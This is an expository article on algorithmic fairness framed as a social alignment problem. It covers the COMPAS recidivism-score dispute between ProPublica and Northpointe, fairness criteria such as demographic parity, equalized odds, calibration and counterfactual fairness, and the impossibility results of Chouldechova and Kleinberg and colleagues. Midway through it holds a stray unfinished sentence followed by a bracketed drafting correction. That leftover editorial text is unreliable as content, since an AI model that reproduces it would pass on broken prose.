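# Algorithmic fairness as a social alignment problem: impossibility results and the fairness-accuracy trade-off

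## Predictive systems, social goals and the COMPAS dispute

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions treat different groups of people. It draws on computer science, statistics, law and moral philosophy. Most of the systems it studies are simple. Software uses an organisation's records about a person to calculate a number, which a bank, employer, hospital or court then uses to make a decision about that person. Such a system can predict well overall and still cause members of one group to be wrongly denied a loan, or wrongly kept in jail, more often than members of another. The best-known example is COMPAS, which scores the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016, a team of journalists and the company behind the score examined the same defendants in one Florida county and reached opposite conclusions about whether it was biased. Much of the later theory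 started from their disagreement.

### From records to a decision

A predictive system learns from past cases with recorded outcomes. The recorded outcome is called the label, written Y. For a risk score in criminal justice, Y = 1 usually means that the police rearrested the person within two years, and Y = 0 means that they did not. People with Y = 1 form the positive class, where "positive" means only that the outcome occurred. The label is seldom exactly what users care about. Courts care about reoffending, but nobody observes it directly, so rearrest serves as a proxy, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes.

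The designers use the past cases to fit a formula that turns a new person's record into a score, which users often read as the probability that Y = 1. To classify people, somebody also has to choose a threshold. The system then labels everyone who scores above it as positive, which in this setting means "high risk".

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions use it. The tool collects answers to 137 questions about criminal history, social environment, personality and attitudes, and uses them to score 43 scales. Some scales predict an outcome, and others identify needs, such as treatment. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most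 of the answers are needs factors and are not used to predict risk, although people sometimes assume that all 137 are. The scale for violent reoffending has five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, vocational and educational problems, current age, and age at first arrest. The formula produces a raw score, which the software converts into a decile from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference population. Deciles 1 to 4 normally count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, though jurisdictions can change the cut-offs. Northpointe has published which variables enter each scale but keeps the weights secret.

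Each agency that uses COMPAS decides what to do with the scores. The New Mexico jail that Severson studied uses them to choose a custody level for each inmate, and its classification policy allows staff to override the recommendation, which they did in about 4.8% of cases. Broward County, Florida, where the 2016 dispute was centered, used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The consequences of a mistake therefore differ between the two uses.

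To count the mistakes, one sorts people by what the system predicted and what then happened. The result is a table of four cells, the confusion matrix. Here is one for 100 invented defendants:

| | Classified as low risk | Classified as high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest (Y = 0) | 40 true negatives | 20 false positives | 60 |
| New arrest (Y = 1) | 10 false negatives | 30 true positives | 40 |
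| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of the group with a positive label, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the system classifies as positive, 20 of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label whom it classifies as negative, 10 of 40, or 25%. The positive predictive value is the share of people it classifies as positive who have a positive label, 30 of 50, or 60%.

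These rates are easy to confuse because the same people appear in more than one of them. The 20 false positives make up 33% of the defendants with no new arrest and 40% of the defendants in the high-risk column. Both percentages describe the same mistakes, but with different denominators. The COMPAS dispute is almost entirely about which denominator to use.

The rates also depend on the threshold. If the court raises it so that only 25 defendants count as high risk, and 20 of them are later arrested again, the false positive rate drops to 5 of 60, about 8%, and the positive predictive value rises to 80%. But the false negative rate is then 50%, because 20 of the 40 people who are arrested again were not classified as high risk. With a given score, a user can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

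### Whose goals the system serves

Research on AI alignment asks how to make a system pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, pointed out that this leaves open which people, and proposed two terms. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of the wider society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. (The philosopher Jonker (2023) uses "social alignment" in a similar way, for a concern that research on AI safety has left out.)

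The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. *Aligned with Whom?* gives the example of a system that discriminates unfairly among applicants for jobs or loans. Such a system could still satisfy its operator. For example, a lender might use it to predict default and care only about profit. When the lender turns away an applicant who would have repaid, it loses the interest on one loan, while the applicant may lose a house or a business. If these mistakes are concentrated in one neighbourhood or ethnic group, they will barely affect the lender's profits, and the harm will fall on people who have no say in how the system works.

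Unequal treatment can also come from a failure of direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who wants a résumé screener free of racial bias and so leaves race out of the data, but the system uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race and reproduces the old bias. They class this as a direct alignment failure because the developer did not get what he wanted. If he were indifferent to fairness, or unwilling to give up something else for it, a system that did what he wanted could still be biased, and that would be a social alignment problem.

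Social alignment is also difficult because society often has no settled goals to align with. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule except dictatorship can meet a few mild conditions and always turn individual preferences into a consistent group ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard in *Aligned with Whom?*, where a system is socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which people generally agree, even if these leave many choices open. One of their examples of general agreement is that avoiding active discrimination against minorities is desirable. Everyone in the COMPAS dispute would have accepted this, but they disagreed about which patterns in a system's predictions count as discrimination.

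### What ProPublica found

On 23 May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article on risk scores in American courts that discussed COMPAS. Its headline called risk-scoring software "biased against blacks". *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains that ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records up to 1 April 2016. A random check of 400 cases found matching errors in 3.75%. ProPublica defined recidivism, or reoffending, as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, some municipal offences and arrests for missing a court date.

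For the comparison that made the article famous they used 7,214 defendants and split the scores in two. Low stayed low, and medium and high together became "higher risk", on the ground that Northpointe's own guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in both. The counts for the two largest groups were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
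| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had received a higher score, a false positive rate of about 45%. This was nearly twice the rate for white defendants, which was 23% (349 of 1,488). Among defendants with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants, so the false negative rate was much higher for white defendants.

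Larson and colleagues also fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. With prior crimes, age, gender and later recidivism held fixed, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score. This figure matches the false positive rate only by coincidence.

### The reply from Northpointe and from criminologists

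Northpointe did not dispute the counts, but argued in a paper quoted by ProPublica that the difference in error rates "does not show evidence of bias" and is what one should expect when an unbiased rule scores groups whose scores are distributed differently. The company instead compared rearrest rates among defendants with higher scores. Within two years, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants in this group had a new arrest, so a higher score meant nearly the same thing for both races. Northpointe said error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This argument has some force because a judge who sees a score of 7 does not know whether the defendant will reoffend, and so cannot use a rate defined only among those who will or only among those who won't. The judge can use the rearrest rate of people who scored 7, provided that it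 is the same for every group.

In September 2016 three researchers with no stake in COMPAS took the same view, much more sharply. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed 5,278 of the black and white defendants with the methods psychologists use to test exams for bias. They found that defendants with the same score were roughly as likely to be rearrested in each group, a property called calibration. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were rearrested, compared with 53% and 56% for medium scores and 73% and 75% for high scores. Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex barely improved the prediction. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not about 69% of the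 time among white defendants and 70% among black defendants.

These figures seem to me... 

[Correction: the unfinished line just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted.]

The groups do not match perfectly. Where they differ, black defendants have more new arrests at each score level. If the score exaggerated their risk, one would expect them to have fewer.

Flores and colleagues raised other objections, some stronger than others. They were right that ProPublica had inferred a difference between the groups from a test result that missed the usual standard of significance, even with a sample of more than 10,000. They also complained that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation and parole, whereas ProPublica studied defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County did use those scales for defendants awaiting trial, so the complaint applies at least as much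 to the county's practice as to ProPublica's analysis. Their objection to grouping medium scores with high ones matters little to the main point. In their own tables, when only high scores are treated as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fall to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the ratio between them grows.

ProPublica stood by its findings. It replied that Northpointe had described the score from its customers' point of view, and that the score looks different to a defendant it wrongly marks as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told the newsroom that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The reply also confused two denominators, which is easy to do with these rates. It described the 45% as the share of black, higher-risk defendants whom the score had misclassified,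 but the figure is the share of black defendants with no new arrest whom the score had rated higher risk. Among defendants with a higher score, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the error rate as the reply described it was higher for white defendants.

The contrast between customer and defendant roughly matches the one between direct and social alignment. A score with a stable meaning serves the judge who relies on it, while a false positive harms the jailed defendant. But a judge is supposed to act for the public, and a false negative harms a future victim, who does not operate the system either. Flores and colleagues also had a social goal. They feared that the article would discourage legislators from using risk assessment, which they thought was more accurate than unaided judgment and a possible way out of mass incarceration.

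### An error in the data

Both sides of the dispute used a flawed dataset, as Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody the county assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. The dataset therefore included 998 extra recidivists. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

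Correcting the mistake lowers the positive predictive value but has little or no effect on the error rates. The false positive rate does not change because it uses only people with no new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate uses only people with a new arrest, and it hardly changes because the 998 people removed had nearly the same mix of low and higher scores as the other recidivists. The positive predictive value uses both groups, so it drops when only recidivists are removed.

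| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's central finding thus holds after its error is corrected. The correction somewhat weakens Northpointe's defence, because the gap in positive predictive value widens from about four percentage points to six, and slightly more than half of white defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest. Still, when Barenstein redrew other researchers' charts of reoffending by score and race, the levels fell but the pattern between the groups stayed much the same. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had spotted the error, although both had worked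 with the data. The error has also persisted in later research. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, published in October 2026, tests a new method on 6,172 of ProPublica's defendants, 2,809 of them (45.5%) recidivists.

The disagreement remains after the correction. Black defendants without a new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher score, yet a higher score meant broadly similar things for both groups. Both findings come from the same four counts for each group, and both sides' arithmetic can be right. Northpointe could have chosen other questions or weights, and the county could have moved the threshold. Could any instrument have given both groups equal error rates, as ProPublica wanted, and scores that meant the same thing, as Northpointe wanted?

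## Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration

Whether one instrument could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe depends on which definition of "bias" each used. Researchers have since defined dozens of criteria for comparing groups. Most are variants of three, which require groups to have equal selection rates, equal error rates, or an equal frequency of the outcome among people with the same score.

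The definitions of the three criteria use four variables. G is a person's group, Y is the label, S is the score, and D is the decision, with D = 1 when the person is classified as positive. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of a positive decision for a member of group A, where the vertical bar means "given that". Two variables are independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other.

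### One test, two groups

Suppose a college gives applicants for a training course a pass-or-fail entry test, but for one year admits everyone, whatever their result, to find out who completes the course. Y = 1 means the person completes it. A positive decision here is something people want, unlike in the COMPAS case. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B complete the course. In both groups, 80% of the people who complete the course had passed the test, as had 20% of those who do not complete it.

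| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the course (Y = 1) | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, passed the test | 400 | 160 |
| Do not complete it (Y = 0) | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, passed the test | 100 | 160 |
| All who passed | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| Share of passers who complete | 80% | 50% |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the decision to be independent of group:

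P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

If the college selected everyone who passed, it would violate this, since it would take 50% of group A and 32% of group B.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion called equalized odds. It requires the decision to be independent of group given the label:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

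With y = 1 this means equal true positive rates, and with y = 0 equal false positive rates. The entry test satisfies both. Equal opportunity, from the same paper, requires only the condition for y = 1. Hardt and his co-authors had in mind labels for which Y = 1 is the better outcome, such as repaying a loan, so that the criterion protects people who would repay. In the COMPAS data Y = 1 is rearrest, so equal opportunity taken literally would compare only the defendants who were rearrested, while ProPublica's main complaint was about those who were not.

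Calibration within groups requires that

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

The first equality means that the label is independent of group given the score. The second also lets users read the score as a probability. If the first holds, anyone who knows how often the outcome occurs at each score can satisfy the second by replacing the score with that frequency. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only the first equality to call a score well-calibrated.

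Predictive parity applies the same idea to the decision, and only to positive decisions:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The entry test is not calibrated across the two groups. Of the applicants who passed, 80% in group A and 50% in group B go on to complete the course. Of those who failed, 20% in group A and about 6% in group B complete it.

In these terms, ProPublica's case against COMPAS rested on equalized odds. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the basis of predictive parity, and Flores and colleagues defended it on the basis of calibration. Nobody in the dispute argued for demographic parity, which COMPAS was far from meeting. In ProPublica's data, 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants had a medium or high score.

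### What a threshold does to calibration

A score can be calibrated in both groups and still fail predictive parity at a given threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and 400 people in each group score above it. In group A, 300 of them score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6, while in group B, 100 score 0.9 and 300 score 0.6. Because the score is calibrated, 270 + 60 = 330 of the 400 people selected from group A have a positive label (82.5%), compared with 90 + 180 = 270 of the 400 from group B (67.5%). Each score corresponds to the same probability of a positive label in both groups, but the people selected from group A have higher scores on average.

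Chouldechova explains that, in general, a calibrated score can violate predictive parity because predictive parity depends on how scores are distributed within each group, which calibration does not restrict. A gap in positive predictive value like the one in the COMPAS data therefore does not by itself show that a score is miscalibrated. If the score has only two values, as with the entry test, calibration implies predictive parity.

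Unlike calibration, demographic parity and equalized odds still hold after one threshold is applied to everybody's score. If the score is independent of group, or independent of group given the label, then so is the resulting decision.

### Equal selection rates

The best reason for demographic parity is that it does not use the label. If past injustice has shaped the recorded outcomes, a criterion that treats Y as the truth will carry that injustice into new decisions. Perhaps group B's completion rate is low because its members went to worse schools or have to work at night to pay the fees. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* loosely connects demographic parity with a broad view of equality of opportunity, on which people of equal ability and ambition should be able to realise their potential equally well. Someone who thinks that ability and ambition do not differ between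 the groups will see unequal selection rates as a sign that something went wrong earlier. However, the chapter makes governments and taxpayers responsible for correcting this over the whole of people's lives. Parity in a single admissions decision comes late in an applicant's education and does not improve the schools.

Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for employment and admissions, where the law may require an organisation to take people in equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting recidivism. American discrimination law has a looser version, the "80% rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The entry test fails even this rule, since one group's selection rate of 32% is 64% of the other's 50%.

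In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) accepted that demographic parity can be desirable, but gave three examples of outcomes that satisfy it and are still plainly unfair to individuals.

The first problem is reduced utility. For example, the most talented students in one group may go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer who wants the most talented people and selects for economics may then take equal shares of both groups and still choose the wrong members of one group.

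The second example is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that it can later point to their poor record. The college could do this by taking the 500 members of group A who passed the test and choosing 500 members of group B by lottery. The selection rates would be equal, but 80% of the students from group A would complete the course and only about 20% of those from group B. A careless college might do the same without malice. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the best ones.

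The third is subset targeting. Parity for a group does not imply parity for the smaller groups inside it. An advertiser could show an ad to equal shares of people with and without HIV but, among those with HIV, show it mostly to people who have AIDS.

Demographic parity is too weak in all three examples, but it can also be too strong, because it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. If the college knew exactly who would complete the course, it would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. To fill the same 700 places with equal selection rates, it would have to take 350 from each group, turning away 150 people who would complete the course and admitting 150 who would not. Hardt and colleagues think this is a serious flaw, since a predictor that matches what actually happens "can hardly be considered discriminatory". That seems right if the label is sound,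 but someone who believes that group B's completion rate is itself a product of discrimination has no reason to accept it.

### Equal error rates

Equalized odds always permits the perfect predictor, which is a large part of its appeal. Under this criterion, people with the same outcome run the same risk of a mistake whichever group they belong to. It also gives a lender a reason to reduce mistakes about a small minority that would otherwise barely affect its profits. The lender cannot profit from its better accuracy for the majority until it predicts equally well for everyone. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker.

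On its own the criterion does not require any accuracy. Selecting everybody satisfies it, and so does tossing a coin for each applicant.

Biased labels are the hardest case for equalized odds. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. The police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more heavily, and where people live depends on their race because housing is segregated. A negative label in such data means that the police did not catch the person. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people break the law equally often, but the police arrest 200 people from one and 100 from the other. A predictor with an 80% true positive rate and a 20% false positive rate in both groups would flag 320 people in the heavily policed group and 260 in the other. It would satisfy equalized odds but still reproduce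 part of the difference in policing.

Some philosophers also doubt that equal error rates matter morally at all, even with a good label.

### Equal meaning

The entry test illustrates the main argument for calibration. Suppose the college wants only students with at least a 60% chance of completing the course. If it can see which group people belong to, it will admit everyone from group A who passed but nobody from group B, where a pass means only a 50% chance. A test with equal error rates thus gives a self-interested user a motive to discriminate by group. A calibrated score removes this motive because, as Hardt and colleagues explain, it already contains everything that group membership could add to the prediction, so the user's best decision depends on the score alone. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long accepted calibration as a standard of fairness, which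 they call freedom from predictive bias.

Calibration still allows very crude discrimination. If the college gives every member of group A a score of 0.5 and every member of group B a score of 0.2, the scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups, because half of group A and a fifth of group B complete the course. With a threshold of 0.3, the college admits all of group A and rejects all of group B, including the 200 people who would have completed the course. Lenders who practised redlining treated people in much the same way when they refused financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or not white.

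Ordinary training also often produces a model that is roughly calibrated in each group, provided the model fits the data well and group membership can be determined from the data. Requiring calibration may therefore change little in practice. Hardt and colleagues see calibration less as a protection against discrimination than as a sign that the score makes full use of group membership.

### Why leaving out the group fails

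A much simpler rule, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, is to delete group membership from the data. It fails because the remaining data, such as names and addresses, usually still indicate a person's group, as with the résumé screener whose developer left out race.

Many facts that are each only weakly informative can together reveal which group a person belongs to. If a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone visits a certain website, is true of 55% of one group and 45% of another group of the same size, guessing people's group from it is right 55% of the time. With 100 such facts, independent of one another within each group, guessing from the number that are true of a person is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 about 98%. Browsing histories contain far more than 400 facts. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, deleting the fields for a gay man's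 sex and for whom he is interested in from his Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide that he is gay, because his male friends' declared preferences help to predict it.

*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes how St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its screening of applicants using records of earlier staff decisions. Staff had rejected applications with mistakes in English, which were more common among non-native speakers. The system came to associate birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after the applicants' English had improved.

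When other features encode race well enough, a race-blind rule becomes the same as one that uses race to maximise profit. Demographic parity avoids this weakness because it constrains the decision, whatever information was used to make it.

Ignoring group membership can even create errors. The employer who selected for economics chose the wrong people because he didn't consider which group each candidate belonged to. If he had, he could have looked for engineers in one group and economists in the other.

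### Two stories behind the same numbers

The three families of criteria use only the label, the group, and the score or decision. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. An auditor can check them without knowing how a score works, which is useful when the formula is secret, as with COMPAS. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that oblivious criteria cannot distinguish between some cases that look very different morally. Their proof constructs two imaginary worlds, retold here as stories about a lender. In both, the two groups, coded G = 1 and G = −1, are equally large, and the label is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who do not.

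In the first world, members of group 1 are more likely to repay. A record of financial activity, X, equals repayment, Y, plus random noise that doesn't depend on group. A score based on X alone would satisfy equalized odds, but the best possible score also uses group and equals X + G. Two people with identical records then get different scores because they belong to different groups, which looks like profiling.

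In the second world, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, W. It is 1/(1 + e^(−2W)) in both groups, but members of group 1 tend to be richer. The best score is W, so the lender never considers the group and gives equally wealthy people the same score.

The paper chooses the distributions so that W in the second world behaves exactly like X + G in the first. The chance of repaying in the first world is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2(X + G))), the same formula with X + G in place of wealth. In both worlds, a member of group 1 with a score of 1 has an 88% chance of repaying, and a member of group −1 with a score of −1 has a 12% chance. These two people differ in wealth in the second world, but in the first they both have a record of 0 and differ only in their group.

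Since the scores, labels and groups occur together with the same frequencies in both worlds, an oblivious criterion must give the same result in both. In each world, the lender's best score violates equalized odds but has the same meaning for both groups. Correcting it to satisfy equalized odds gives X in the first world, which seems right. In the second world the correction gives W − G, which raises the scores of the poorer group and lowers those of the richer one. Some people would welcome that and others would object, but it is not the same kind of change as ending profiling. More data would not settle which world the lender is in, because even a dataset containing every person's group, record and wealth would be consistent with both. Settling it requires knowing or assuming what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of their criterion as a reason to investigate,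 but they do not treat a violation or its absence as proof.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues responded by putting the causal story into the definition. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Write X for everything else observed about the person, and D_B for the decision that this person would have received as a member of group B. For someone in group A, the criterion is

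P(D_A = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D_B = 1 | X = x, G = A)

Both sides describe the same person. The right-hand side is not about actual members of group B who happen to have the same features.

Calculating a counterfactual requires a causal model, which consists of unobserved background factors, U, and equations that produce each observed variable from its causes. Suppose a test result is X = G + U, where G is group membership (0 or 1) and U is knowledge, and a member of group 1 scores 3. To find what this person would have scored in group 0, one infers that U is 2, sets G to 0 while keeping U the same, and recalculates X, which falls to 2. A decision based on X could therefore change, but a decision based on U would not. In general, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect, directly or indirectly.

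One of the paper's examples shows how fairness through unawareness can produce unfair prices that using race would correct. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour and ignores race will overcharge members of that race. If it includes race in a linear model, the model can subtract the part of the preference for red that comes from race, and the remainder reflects only aggressiveness.

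If group membership affects whether people repay, even a perfect predictor of repayment violates the criterion. Kusner and colleagues accept this because people may default for reasons outside their control, for instance after a prejudiced employer has refused them a job. In the lender example, if group affects repayment in the first world and wealth in the second, the best score violates the criterion in both worlds, and so does the record X that had seemed fair. Recovering the intuitive verdict therefore requires both knowing the causes and deciding which causal paths from group to outcome are unfair. Path-specific versions of the criterion permit some of these paths.

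This strictness brings counterfactual fairness close to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The first claim is easy to see, since a decision that uses only factors unaffected by and uncorrelated with group membership will select equal shares of each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. The original paper on counterfactual fairness already gives a reason to doubt it, warning that an equal average can hide strong discrimination against half of the individuals and strong favouritism towards the other half.

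How much one must assume depends on the data. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption and tested them on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The weakest level uses only observed facts that race and sex do not affect, and they thought the survey contained none. The next adds a hidden variable, which they called knowledge, that influences the grades and the exam result. The strongest treats each result as a fixed effect of race and sex plus an individual remainder, and uses only the remainders for prediction. The typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) was 0.873 for a model that used everything, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 with the knowledge variable and 0.918 with the remainders. The last two errors are about 5 to 6% higher than the first. They also changed the race of simulated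 students and found that the predictions of the first two models shifted. But they had generated these students from their own knowledge model, so the check is valid only if that model is true.

No experiment could fully remove that assumption. The paper concedes that the structural equations of a causal model are "in general unfalsifiable" because infinitely many sets of them fit the same data, including experimental data. It recommends treating whatever survives testing as conjecture.

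It is also unclear what changing someone's race means. Researchers can change the name on a job application, but this alters only how an employer perceives the applicant's race, not the applicant's upbringing or neighbourhood. Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, which might be possible one at a time but not all together. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that the definition has no content until somebody chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids part of the difficulty by using counterfactual criteria that do not involve changing a legally protected characteristic.

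## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When two groups have different base rates, no realistic instrument can meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria. Several researchers proved versions of this at about the same time in 2016. Chouldechova's proof, the shortest, concerns a score divided into high and low risk and needs only arithmetic on the confusion matrix.

### An identity in the confusion matrix

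Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN people with a positive label, and the classifier catches a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of true positives is therefore

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

The other (1 − p)N people have a negative label, so with a false positive rate of FPR the number of false positives is

FP = (1 − p)N × FPR

The positive predictive value, PPV, is TP/(TP + FP), which means that there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. With a PPV of 80%, for example, there is one false positive for every four true positives. Putting the two expressions above into FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

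FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This equation holds for any classifier with at least one true positive. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds of a positive label, which the classifier's designer cannot change. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the other two factors are equal, so the false positive rates must differ in the same ratio as the odds.

The college's entry test had equal error rates, but a pass meant an 80% chance of completing the course in group A and only 50% in group B. Suppose the college redesigns the test so that a pass means 80% in group B too, while 80% of the people who complete the course still pass. The odds of completing the course are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rate in group B has to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Of group B's 200 completers, 160 pass, so only 40 of its 800 non-completers can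 pass. A non-completer now has a 20% chance of passing in group A and a 5% chance in group B, so the error rates are no longer equal.

Changing the true positive rate in group B does not help much. Even if all 200 completers passed, only 50 non-completers could pass at a PPV of 80%, a false positive rate of 6.25%. The college could instead lower the PPV to 50% in both groups, but at the same true positive rate it would then have to pass 400 of the 500 non-completers in group A. Or it could cut the false positive rate in group A to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but then only 20% of group A's completers would pass. The college can equalise any two of the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the PPV, but the third will then differ between the groups.

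The COMPAS figures fit the same pattern. These are the rounded rates from the tables that Larson and colleagues published for ProPublica:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest | 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 | 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 |
| False positives per true positive | 0.37/0.63 = 0.59 | 0.41/0.59 = 0.69 |
| True positive rate | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Product (false positive rate) | 0.44 | 0.23 |

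The observed rates were 45% and 23%, and the small discrepancy comes from rounding.

Base rates account for only part of the difference. The false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, while the odds of a new arrest were 1.6 times as high. The rest comes from the true positive rate, which was also higher for black defendants, partly offset by their slightly higher PPV. If Northpointe had equalised the true positive rate and PPV, black defendants without a new arrest would still have been 1.6 times as likely as white ones to get a higher score. Correcting the data error that Barenstein found does not change this conclusion, because the base rates become 43% and 30%, and the ratio of the odds is about 1.7.

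Moving the cut-off would not have resolved the conflict either. Chouldechova checked every cut-off and found that the error rates differed between the groups across the range, while COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity whenever "high risk" meant a score above a cut-off of 4 or higher. Some critics of ProPublica preferred a cut-off of 7. She pointed out that such a high cut-off misses many people who are later arrested, even though published estimates put the cost of a missed reoffender at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false alarm.

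She also worked out how unequal error rates affect punishment. Suppose a court gives the longest penalty allowed to everyone it classifies as high risk and the shortest to everyone else. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest penalties. If a higher COMPAS score added 60 days in jail, black defendants with no new arrest would spend about 13 more days in jail, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest.

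### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that the conflict remains even without a threshold, which puts people with quite different risks into a single category. The paper replaced equal error rates with two conditions on average scores. Balance for the positive class requires people with a positive label to have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same of people with a negative label. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, these conditions amount to equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

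"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a score can be calibrated within groups and balanced for both classes only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, ten people with a score of 0.3 include three with a positive label, and their scores also add up to three. Adding over all the scores in a group, the total equals the number of people with a positive label. Let x be the average score of people with a negative label and y that of people with a positive label. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

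(1 − p)x + py = p

Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups, so one pair of values must satisfy this equation for both base rates. Each base rate gives a straight line through the point x = 0, y = 1. If the base rates differ, the lines have different slopes and meet only at that point. Prediction is perfect there, because everyone with a negative label has a score of 0 and everyone with a positive label has a score of 1.

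The equation is equivalent to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y), where the odds p/(1 − p) are a multiplier, as in Chouldechova's identity.

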